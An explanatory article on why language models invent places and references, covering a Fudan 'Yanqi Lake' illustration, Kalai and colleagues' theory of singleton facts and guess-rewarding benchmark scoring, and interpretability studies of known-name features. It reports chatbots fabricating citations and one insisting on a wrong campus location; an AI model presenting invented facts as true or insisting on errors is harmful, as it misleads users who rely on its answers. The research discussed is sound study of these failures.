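# Places and references that language models invent, and how to check them

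## What counts as an invented place or reference

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes name a place, paper, court case or software package that does not exist, and they word the answer just as they would for a real one. These inventions are one kind of hallucination, the usual term for false output that a model presents as fact. One example is a "Yanqi Lake" on the campus of Fudan University in Shanghai. The real Yanqi Lake is roughly a thousand kilometres to the north. Its address is in Beijing's Huairou District, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Yanqi Lake Scenic Area*. A reader could easily believe the Shanghai version because there is a university beside the real lake. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences began using its Yanqi Lake Campus in September 2015, according to *Campuses*, a guide to the university from the physics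 centre ICTP-AP.

No published report of a particular chatbot making this claim has turned up, so it serves here as an illustration, not a documented incident. It is a useful example because many true facts resemble the false claim. Fudan has a Yan Garden, and Shanghai Daily's *Fudan campus dazzles with scenic delights* describes its small wooden bridges and flowing water. Zhou (2020), in *A postcard walk keeps you posted with Fudan's seasonal beauty*, explains that the "Yan" in the garden's name means swallow. The "Yan" in Yanqi means wild goose and is a different Chinese character, but the two look identical in the Latin alphabet. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences also has an education base in Shanghai. Whether any of these connections would lead a model to make the error is guesswork. Zhou's photo tour of Fudan's four campuses includes a lotus pond and a fountain but no lake,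 which suggests the claim is false, but a proper check needs a gazetteer (an index of place names with their locations).

### How a language model writes

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps:

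P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". That product has no separate term for whether the thing exists. Suppose a user asks what the lake at Fudan is called. The question rests on a false premise, that Fudan has a lake. "There isn't one" is a possible continuation, but so is any lake name that appears near a mention of a Chinese university in the training text.

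The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. In post-training, they train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. This turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions, and it can also teach abstention, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to name anything.

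*Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a small demonstration with LLaMA2-13B, an older model from Meta. Given the words "Fudan University is located in", the model continued with Shanghai, a founding date of 1905 and "over 40,000 students". The researchers then multiplied one randomly chosen dimension of the weights by ten. This barely changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, which rose from 5.877 to 5.914. The altered model still wrote Shanghai and 1905, but now gave 34,000 students and 8,885 staff. This is weak evidence, because it compares a single output from each version and models vary from run to run. Still, the details that changed are the ones a typical article about Fudan is less likely to repeat.

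Retrieval means fetching documents or search results for the model to use while it answers. The software runs a search and adds what it finds to the text the model is continuing, so the answer can draw on those pages and link to them. Without retrieval, the model has only its weights, which don't tie each fact to the document it came from. When a user asks such a model for a source, it writes the reference the way it writes everything else, producing a likely surname, then a likely year, and so on through the page numbers. Many of these references are correct, because a famous paper's details often appear together in the training text. But the model wrote them all without consulting a document, and the false ones look the same as the correct ones.

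LLMpedia's *Fudan University* is a long example of this. LLMpedia is an experimental encyclopedia that language models write without retrieval, and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the Fudan article. The article names the real Guanghua Tower and the real Jiangwan, Fenglin and Zhangjiang campuses. It also names a Yanqi Lake, which Fudan does not have, and misspells the Zibin Building, which students call the small White House, as the "Zibing Building". LLMpedia prints a warning at the top of the page. Most chatbot answers look much more authoritative, and *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying AI hallucinations, raises the concern that users will assume such text works like a traditional information source.

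### Kinds of invented name

A name is invented if a model presents it as the name of a real place, work, person or product, but nothing by that name fits the model's description. This includes cases like Yanqi Lake, where the lake and the university both exist and only the combination is false. An invented reference is the same thing for a source, such as a book, court case, archive or web address.

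The plainest case is a name for something that doesn't exist. Tax Research UK's *chat gpt a word of warning* (2025) describes a blogger who asked ChatGPT to find one of his own posts that he had lost track of, and to list ten more of his articles on the same theme with Harvard-style references and full web addresses. Some of the titles didn't sound like him. He checked three, and none of them existed, although each had a precise title and an address that included a publication date. He knew what he had written, an advantage few readers have. A Fudan graduate student quoted in China Services Info's *Faculty, students face growing AI challenges* relied on a database instead. Her AI literature searches sometimes returned papers that were missing from CNKI, the main Chinese academic index. A paper's absence from an index is good evidence that it was invented, but not quite proof, because no index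 holds everything.

Models can supply this sort of detail in any period or style. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on five gigabytes of classical Chinese and tested on openings that were true, false or half true. One opening correctly stated that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination in 1057, then added that he presented the art of flight. The model continued in the style of an official history, writing that the emperor approved, Su Shi submitted a new record in two volumes, the court sent it to the History Office, and a further work in thirty-two volumes followed. Asked what the internet is, the same model wrote about manufacturing, freight and naval trials, and ended with an imperial edict of approval. The perplexity of the prompt was 50.5 for Su Shi's flight and 4,303.5 for the internet, so the model's internal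 measurements reflected the unfamiliar question, but its answer expressed no doubt. The behavior of such a small, specialized model is weak evidence of how often a commercial chatbot would do the same, but it clearly shows that a model can write fluently about a subject without having any knowledge of it.

Other invented names combine two real ones. The "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which tourists in Peru set out to find, combined the names of two actual places. Blends are harder to catch than pure inventions because a quick search for either half finds something real.

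Some inventions put a real name in the wrong place, as with Yanqi Lake. 郭 (2026), in *AI 不會說謊，它只是把假的說得像真的*, describes a case from Taiwan. A university student had died trying to save an elderly man from drowning, which reminded her of a schoolbook story about a fisherman who died nearly sixty years earlier trying to save a student called Zhang Guoquan. She asked Google's NotebookLM to pull the two stories together, and it told her that the elderly man was also called Zhang Guoquan. She nearly used the coincidence, but when she went back through the coverage, she found that every outlet had given only his surname, Zhang. NotebookLM works from documents the user supplies, so having sources does not rule out this error. Models can also misplace real locations. Soha's *AI thông tin sai và trách nhiệm bồi thường* reports that a chatbot gave a Chinese user the wrong location for a university's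 main campus and then insisted it was correct.

A reference can also point to a real work but get its details wrong. For example, *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* is a real 2023 paper by Cheng, Sun and colleagues at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A reference that credited it to a team in Beijing and dated it 2021 would be false, but anyone who searched for the title would still find the paper. How much this matters depends on which detail is wrong. A year that is off by one is a mistake people make too. A wrong DOI, the permanent identifier registered for a publication, can lead to a different paper or to nothing.

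Last, a model may cite a source correctly but attach a false claim to it. No name is invented in this case, but a reader who relies on the citation is still misled. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* covers HalluHard, a test from Swiss and German researchers that scores whether the cited source exists ("reference grounding") separately from whether it supports the claim ("content grounding"). In one of the researchers' examples, a model cited a real source about SimpleQA, a question-answering benchmark, but made up part of the source's contents.

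HalluHard's results show why it is useful to separate reference errors from content errors. On research questions, web search cut the reference error rate of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, from 38.6 to 7 percent. The content error rate fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent, which was still about four times the reference error rate. Someone who checks only that each source exists would therefore miss the more common kind of error.

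Other published taxonomies make similar distinctions, though not always identical ones. HKU Business School's *AI大語言模型幻覺控制能力深度評測報告* (2025), an evaluation of 37 Chinese and American models, separates factual hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the context. It divides factual hallucinations into misusing known information, such as crediting one person's deed to another, and making up events or data where the information is unknown. The misplaced rescue victim is an example of the first, and the blogger's phantom articles are an example of the second. The HAD taxonomy separates fabricated entities from fictional attribution, which is roughly the difference between a paper that doesn't exist and a real one with the wrong author. C-FAITH has a separate class for false references. These differences matter when comparing hallucination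 rates, because a rate that includes unsupported claims will be far higher than one that counts only missing sources.

### Fakes that people plant

Sometimes a model names something unreal because a person made it up and put it online. One deliberate example is bixonimania, a made-up eye disease and the subject of *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*. A model that repeats such a name has reproduced a false document from its training text or a search result, rather than inventing the name itself.

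Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, argues that a set of wrong answers collected by Mike Caulfield were not hallucinations, because they correctly summarised web pages that contained misinformation. Cheng and colleagues draw a related distinction in HalluQA, their benchmark of 450 trick questions in Chinese. They separate factual errors from "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because people so often write them.

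The distinction changes what a reader can learn from a search. If a model has just invented a paper, searching for the title should turn up nothing. If a person planted it, the search will find it, and the reader has to check who published the page and whether any independent source confirms it. Once somebody posts a chatbot's answer online, a later search may find a name the model invented too, and the "Zibing Building" already has a page.

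### The dispute over the word

Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute at Northeastern University, objects to the term "hallucination" because it personifies the models and is vague, according to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, whereas a chatbot writing a bibliography perceives nothing. "Confabulation" is a psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with a false one, without intending to deceive, and its supporters think it better describes what happens when a model lacks a fact. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten disagreed, arguing that in the everyday sense, confabulating would mean knowing the right answer and giving another. The commenter granted that psychiatrists use the word differently, but still preferred "hallucination". Those who say "bullshit" mean it in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's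 sense, as talk produced without regard for whether it is true. That suits a program built to produce likely text, although Frankfurt was describing people, who have something to gain by it. Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, thought warning the public mattered more than finding the exact term, and chose "lie", which implies more of a mind than any of the other terms.

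## Why training leaves a model guessing at rare names

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave a mathematical account of where falsehoods like the lake at Fudan come from. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining leaves a model producing falsehoods about facts its training text seldom mentions, even when that text contains no errors. Post-training could, in their view, teach the model to abstain, but the tests that developers compete on give more points for guessing. The pretraining argument extends a theorem that Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the 2025 paper in Nature in April, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,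 and added an experiment on scoring.

In one example from the 2025 preprint, three chatbots without web search were asked for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, and each invented one. ChatGPT attributed its title to Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek to Harvard in 2005 and Llama to MIT in 2007. Kalai wrote *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. DeepSeek-V3 was also asked for his birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season.

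### From sorting statements to writing them

The argument starts by comparing the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid with the task of writing only valid ones. Writing is at least as hard, because any model that writes text can also be used to sort. The model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so a programmer can pick a cut-off and label statements above it valid and those below it invalid. A model that makes many errors when sorting this way must therefore also write many invalid statements.

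To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They assume that the training text contains only valid statements. The sorting test is half valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half errors, drawn evenly from E. The cut-off is a probability of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their theorem is:

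err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the probability that the model writes an error. On the right, err_iiv is the share of the sorting test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The fraction |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, and is tiny when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

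The inequality follows from the two mistakes a sorter can make. The sorter accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, in which case the model will also write it fairly often. If the sorter instead rejects many valid statements, the statements above the cut-off make up only part of the training text, and a calibrated model gives them only the same share of its output. The rest of the output lies below the cut-off and must be mostly errors, because there are few valid statements and each one there has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The factor of 2 appears because each type of statement is only half of the test.

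Birthdays show how close the theorem's lower bound can be to the real error rate. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The sorter therefore rejects every date, including the right one. It is correct on the invalid half of the test and wrong on the valid half, so err_iiv is one half. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

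The bound is informative only if δ is small, meaning the model is well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If the statements above the cut-off had too much or too little total probability, scaling them all up or down together would make the model better at predicting its training text, so training should already have made that adjustment. OpenAI's own charts for GPT-4 offer indirect support. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that adjusts a model according to scores on its answers. The support is indirect because choosing among four options is much simpler than writing free text.

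### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, the size of err_iiv depends on how many of them the training text leaves out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate their number from singletons, the facts that appear exactly once.

Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 mentions of campus landmarks, and 150 of them are the only mention of their landmark. If you remove one mention at random, there is a 15% chance that its landmark doesn't appear in the other 999. The removed mention stands in for the next one to arrive, so about 15% of future mentions should be of landmarks that don't appear in the collection.

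A calibrated model trained on this collection will give roughly 15% of its probability to landmarks it has never seen, because they would make up about that share of the landmarks in new text. But it has no information about which unseen landmarks are real. False pairings of a lake and a campus far outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 15% goes to landmarks that don't exist. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

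The 2025 version of the theorem covers questions and abstentions as well as free-running text. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The third term allows for bad luck in which facts the sample happened to include, and it is large for small samples. With the 1,000 mentions above it is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the 15% is only an estimate. At a million mentions the term falls to about 0.12, and at 100 million to about 0.015, which would leave a guaranteed error rate of a little over 13% for a well-calibrated model with many possible wrong answers.

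The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), changes the order of events. The right answer to a question that never came up in training had no influence on the model, so the proof can treat that answer as though someone drew it at random after training ended. By then the model's probabilities, and therefore its labels, were already fixed. Against a random answer, those labels are wrong half the time on average. The supplement also shows that the bound couldn't be much higher. It describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and otherwise abstains as often as the training text does or picks at random. This model's error rate stays close to the singleton rate.

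More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, a roughly constant share of items are singletons, meaning they appear only once, however large the collection grows. New text repeats some old singletons but also adds new ones. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, so a fact that appeared on several copies of a page can become a singleton.

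### Why this fits lakes better than papers

The theorem concerns what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. In their model, each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list, and knowing one answer doesn't help with any other. They also assume that each fact can be written only one way, that the training text has no errors, and that users ask the same kinds of questions that appear in the text. They expect messier conditions to raise the error rate. Kalai and Vempala were less sure, and allowed that models might hallucinate less than the bound implies when trained on real documents, which usually contain several facts each.

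Spelling, grammar and arithmetic follow rules that carry over to new cases. A model that has learned to add can get a sum right even if nobody ever wrote it down. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes these systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by seeing them. Which lake is on which campus is mostly arbitrary, so a model that knows the lakes at fifty other universities still can't work out whether Fudan has one. It may know that a lake in Shanghai probably has a Chinese name, but that only makes a wrong answer more convincing.

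The Fudan question also goes beyond the theorem because it has a false premise, and the theorem covers only questions that resemble the training text and have real answers. Kalai and Vempala mention a similar case, a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no true continuation. They treat such prompts as a separate cause of errors that would add to those in their bound.

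Published papers fit the theorem less well. Kalai and Vempala argue that a paper's title rarely appears only once, because researchers want people to find their work. Even a paper that nobody cites is usually listed on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Their theory therefore gives no statistical reason for pretraining to produce fake references, except perhaps to papers only a day or so old. They suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, because a model's weights have to store a huge number of facts besides article titles.

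The 2025 preprint covers that kind of failure under "poor models", meaning models that can't represent a pattern or haven't learned it well. In its example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and answered 1. The two models probably had similar training text but differed in how well they could use it. A model that gets a well-known paper wrong may be failing in a similar way, but neither work tests this for references. The dissertation example doesn't settle the question either, because nobody reports how often Kalai's thesis title appears in the three chatbots' training text.

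### Tests of the singleton prediction

Checking the bound on a commercial model is close to impossible. An outsider would need the training text to count singletons, and would have to measure calibration over whole facts instead of individual words. Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring calibration this way may be intractable, and suggest using artificial data in which each fact has one fixed wording. Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical" in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which has the same title as the preprint.

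In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the share of singletons, which Kalai and Vempala call "monofacts", in the training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* cites these experiments as showing that hallucination rose and fell with that share, as the theory predicts. Miao and Kearns considered treating the bound as an equation, with fixed weights for singletons and miscalibration, but found that the weights changed a great deal with the type of model, its size and the data. They therefore report only the direction of the relationship.

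This is reasonable evidence that rarity causes invention, since the experimenters controlled the rarity. It doesn't show that you can infer a model's error rate directly from its singleton rate. A figure such as 15% for campus landmarks doesn't predict a particular chatbot's error rate, especially because the bound depends on calibration, which post-training changes.

*Innovation* (2026), a later theory paper, points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no separate notion of truth. In the framework, a statement is a fact if it can occur in the source of the training text. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. A planted falsehood such as bixonimania would count as a fact if the source included the page describing it. Kalai and Vempala say they chose this definition to keep the notation simple and that using a separate list of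 true statements would not change the results. The definition still matters for experiments, because a test that marks everything outside the training text as false will count correct new statements as inventions.

### How scoring rewards a guess

If pretraining were the only cause, developers could fix the problem in post-training by teaching the model to say "I don't know" about rare facts. Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training reduces hallucination, but argue that so much remains because of how most tests award points.

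The usual scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 30% chance of naming a lake correctly, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. If a thousand names are equally likely, guessing still scores 0.001 points on average. Abstaining therefore never has a higher expected score, however obscure the question.

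Kalai and colleagues propose a different rule. The test names a confidence target, t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then scores on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a target of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points, and the 30% guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The preprint prints this penalty as 2, a slip that the Nature version corrects.) The table gives average scores for a weak guess and a fairly confident answer. An abstention scores zero in every row.

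| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer with a 30% chance of being right | Answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual rule) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

These scores affect a model directly if developers use them in reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question many times, and the training software scores each attempt and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the model abstains on half its attempts and guesses on the other half, and 30% of its guesses are right. Under the usual rule, the average score is 0.15. Abstentions score 0, which is below average, so training makes them rarer. Lucky guesses score 1, the same as answers the model knows, so training makes them more common. If this goes on long enough, the model stops abstaining.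 With a target of 0.75, the average is −0.9, so abstentions score above average and the same procedure makes them more common.

Test scores can also affect a model that was never trained on the test, because its developer may use them to choose between versions, and a version that admits ignorance will look worse. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, and they suspect that even there "I don't know" may score below a fairly good answer containing an invention. They argue that adding a separate hallucination test wouldn't change much as long as the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

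The paper recommends stating the confidence target in each question. People taking an exam usually know whether wrong answers lose marks, and they adjust how freely they guess. A single model that can read the rule could likewise guess when a mistake loses few marks and abstain when it loses many. The Nature version calls this an open rubric and also offers a friendlier form of the same rule, in which a mistake loses nothing and an abstention earns t points, where t is the target. With 75% credit for abstaining, answering still raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

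### Evidence for the grading argument

The arithmetic isn't in dispute, but the claim that these scoring rules explain much of the invention in real models needs evidence. Kalai and colleagues point to results on the SimpleQA benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer mistakes, yet o4-mini came out slightly ahead on accuracy. With one point deducted for each error, o4-mini would have scored below −0.5 per question. The accuracy ranking clearly favoured the less reliable model. But the example also weakens the strongest form of the argument. OpenAI trained and released GPT-5-mini while accuracy leaderboards were still the norm, which shows that developers can accept a lower score.

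The experiment in the Nature version tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. Each model answered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions in two ways. In the first, it simply answered. In the second, it produced two independent answers and judged whether they agreed. The software kept the first answer if they did and recorded an abstention if they didn't. The second method reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject a method that reduces invention. When Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule into the questions, the incentive shifted towards adopting the method.

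The design made the fall in accuracy almost certain. The second method can only turn answers into abstentions, so it loses some right answers and can't gain any. The experiment is useful because it shows that this happens with strong models on a real test, and that stating the rule can reverse the choice. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each rule and compare how often the models invent things, which would directly test the claim about post-training. They call the experiment stylized and say that it isn't a controlled comparison of the models.

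In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives. This is more modest than the claim that benchmarks make models hallucinate, and it seems about right on the evidence so far. Scoring explains why developers have had little reason to remove guessing, but it hasn't been shown to account for any particular share of the guessing.

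Penalizing wrong answers can also make a model too cautious. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, notes in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful. Vempala told IBM that developers could go further and change pretraining to penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction, but he warned that this might have other undesirable effects. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing about a lake at Fudan, a model can still gain points by naming one on a test that doesn't penalize errors.

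### Whether invention is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, made the much broader claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. In their formal setting, every input has one correct output, which some computer program could produce, and a model hallucinates whenever its output differs. They show that no model can learn every such program, so a general-purpose model must fail on some problems.

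The key step is a diagonal argument, a standard method in logic. It lists every possible model in order, then defines the correct answers so that they differ from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, infers from this that a model can't eliminate hallucination by its own means, such as reasoning step by step, and will always need outside help from retrieval or from people. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a world in which questions can go beyond the training data.

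Kalai and colleagues reply that a model that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. This doesn't refute the diagonal argument, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as a hallucination, including "I don't know". That definition is wrong for someone asking about a campus lake, because a refusal may be unhelpful but doesn't send them to a place that doesn't exist.

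The pretraining theorem doesn't rule out a model that makes no errors, but by its inequality such a model must be badly calibrated. The simple database model is an example. It makes no errors, but it outputs "I don't know" far more often than ordinary text does. Kalai and Vempala had already warned that, despite their paper's title, hallucination was not inevitable. Their result applies to models whose output still matches the statistics of their training text, and post-training can move a model away from those statistics.

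Another objection is that the unavoidable errors may rarely come up. The diagonal argument shows that some input will defeat each model, but not that anyone will type it. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility result but argue that the probability of hallucination can be made very small. On their view, the theorem can't explain the errors that users meet. This objection is strong, because the chatbots that got Kalai's dissertation wrong failed on an ordinary question with a short, published answer, which no limit on what computers can do prevented them from giving.

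Theory suggests that a model has to say less to be more reliable. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies programs that see examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings belonging to it. It measures how often they produce invalid strings and how much of the language they cover. For any error rate above zero, it constructs a family of languages for which no program can get below that rate, however little of the language the program tries to cover. These are worst cases built for a proof, and the program has to keep producing strings, whereas a chatbot can also abstain. To be useful, though, a chatbot has to abstain on the lake at Fudan and still name the one in Huairou, so it needs a way to tell the two apart.

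## What happens inside a model that does not know a name

Researchers have found patterns in the numbers that several models compute while reading a question, and these patterns distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. A model may therefore contain a sign that it has no facts about a name and still write an answer. It is much less clear whether these patterns control if the model answers or abstains, and strong evidence published in 2026 contradicts the simplest version of that idea.

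### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model processes text in layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that several of these studies use, has 26. For each token, it keeps a list of 2,304 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Single numbers are hard to interpret, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all 2,304 numbers that can be present more or less strongly. A direction with a recognisable meaning is called a feature.

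A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that searches for features automatically. It learns to rebuild the list x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each a is the strength of that direction on the current token, and b is a fixed offset. Training penalises the program for rebuilding the list badly and for using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token. Researchers can see which few features are active on "Michael Jordan" and work out what each one stands for by looking at other text that activates it.

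This shows only a correlation. To test for an effect, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of a direction to the list while the model runs (x + αd, where α sets the strength) and see whether the answer changes.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They had Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B complete facts about each one, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They later repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

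Researchers measured how often each feature was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names, and used the difference as its score. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name, to avoid picking one that responded only to a single subject such as basketball. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent "20 Angry Men".

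The steering tests used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined some of them. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of them and could also decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. For example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer when that feature was strengthened. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

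The researchers found these features with a dictionary built from the pretrained model, but the features also changed refusals in the chat model. They suggest that pretraining had already produced a familiarity signal and that post-training connected refusals to it. They also found a way the signal might block recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, carry facts from a name to the position where the answer begins. These heads drew less on unfamiliar names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature had the same effect on familiar names.

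### Refusal as the default

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The researchers drew attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to other features and to the next token. When they asked Haiku in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. When they gave it plain text containing his name to continue, without the chat format, it wrote that he plays pickleball.

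In the graph for the chat version, features related to sport made the name of a sport more likely, while "can't answer" features made an apology more likely. The "can't answer" features had the stronger effect, so Haiku apologized. The chat format itself activates these features, so refusal seems to be Haiku's default for any question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens that default. Michael Jordan's name instead activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

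The researchers checked this by steering the model's features. When they strengthened the known-answer features, Haiku assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features, Haiku sometimes answered the Jordan question with a word like "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unknown-name features did not make it refuse the Jordan question. Most of the edits also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

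The researchers then looked at an error that Haiku made without steering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had activated several of the same features as Jordan's, though more weakly, and these features were inhibiting the refusal. When the researchers suppressed them far enough, Haiku declined to name a paper. Recognising the author was apparently enough to make Haiku answer, and the guess was plausible because both Karpathy and the paper are associated with deep learning.

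Other chat models may lack this default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well several models recognised people's names. Some often answered "unknown" for obscure people, but others always wrote a confident biography.

### Disputes over the known-name account

In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger and newer model. The best feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known name scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so guessing would give 0.5. However, steering with that one feature did not make the model any better at choosing when to refuse.

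Vicentino also switched off 200 features at once. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and right answers fell from 8% to zero. The 8% starting point is strangely low for names labelled as known, so this part of the experiment is hard to interpret.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined the features that Ferrando and colleagues had published for Gemma 2 2B. The original steering added a pattern about twice as large as the whole residual stream, which pushed the unknown-name feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary questions. An edit that large might cause refusals through parts of the model that normally have nothing to do with the feature.

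The original result replicated. On 400 questions about unknown names, the published steering raised abstention from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then set the feature to a high value within its normal range, only at the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. Pushing the feature past its normal range at the same token raised abstention by 12 points.

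They also paired 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown names. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question reproduced 12% of that gap, but it should have reproduced most of it if the feature caused the gap. Copying in the other direction removed 7%. For the known-name feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

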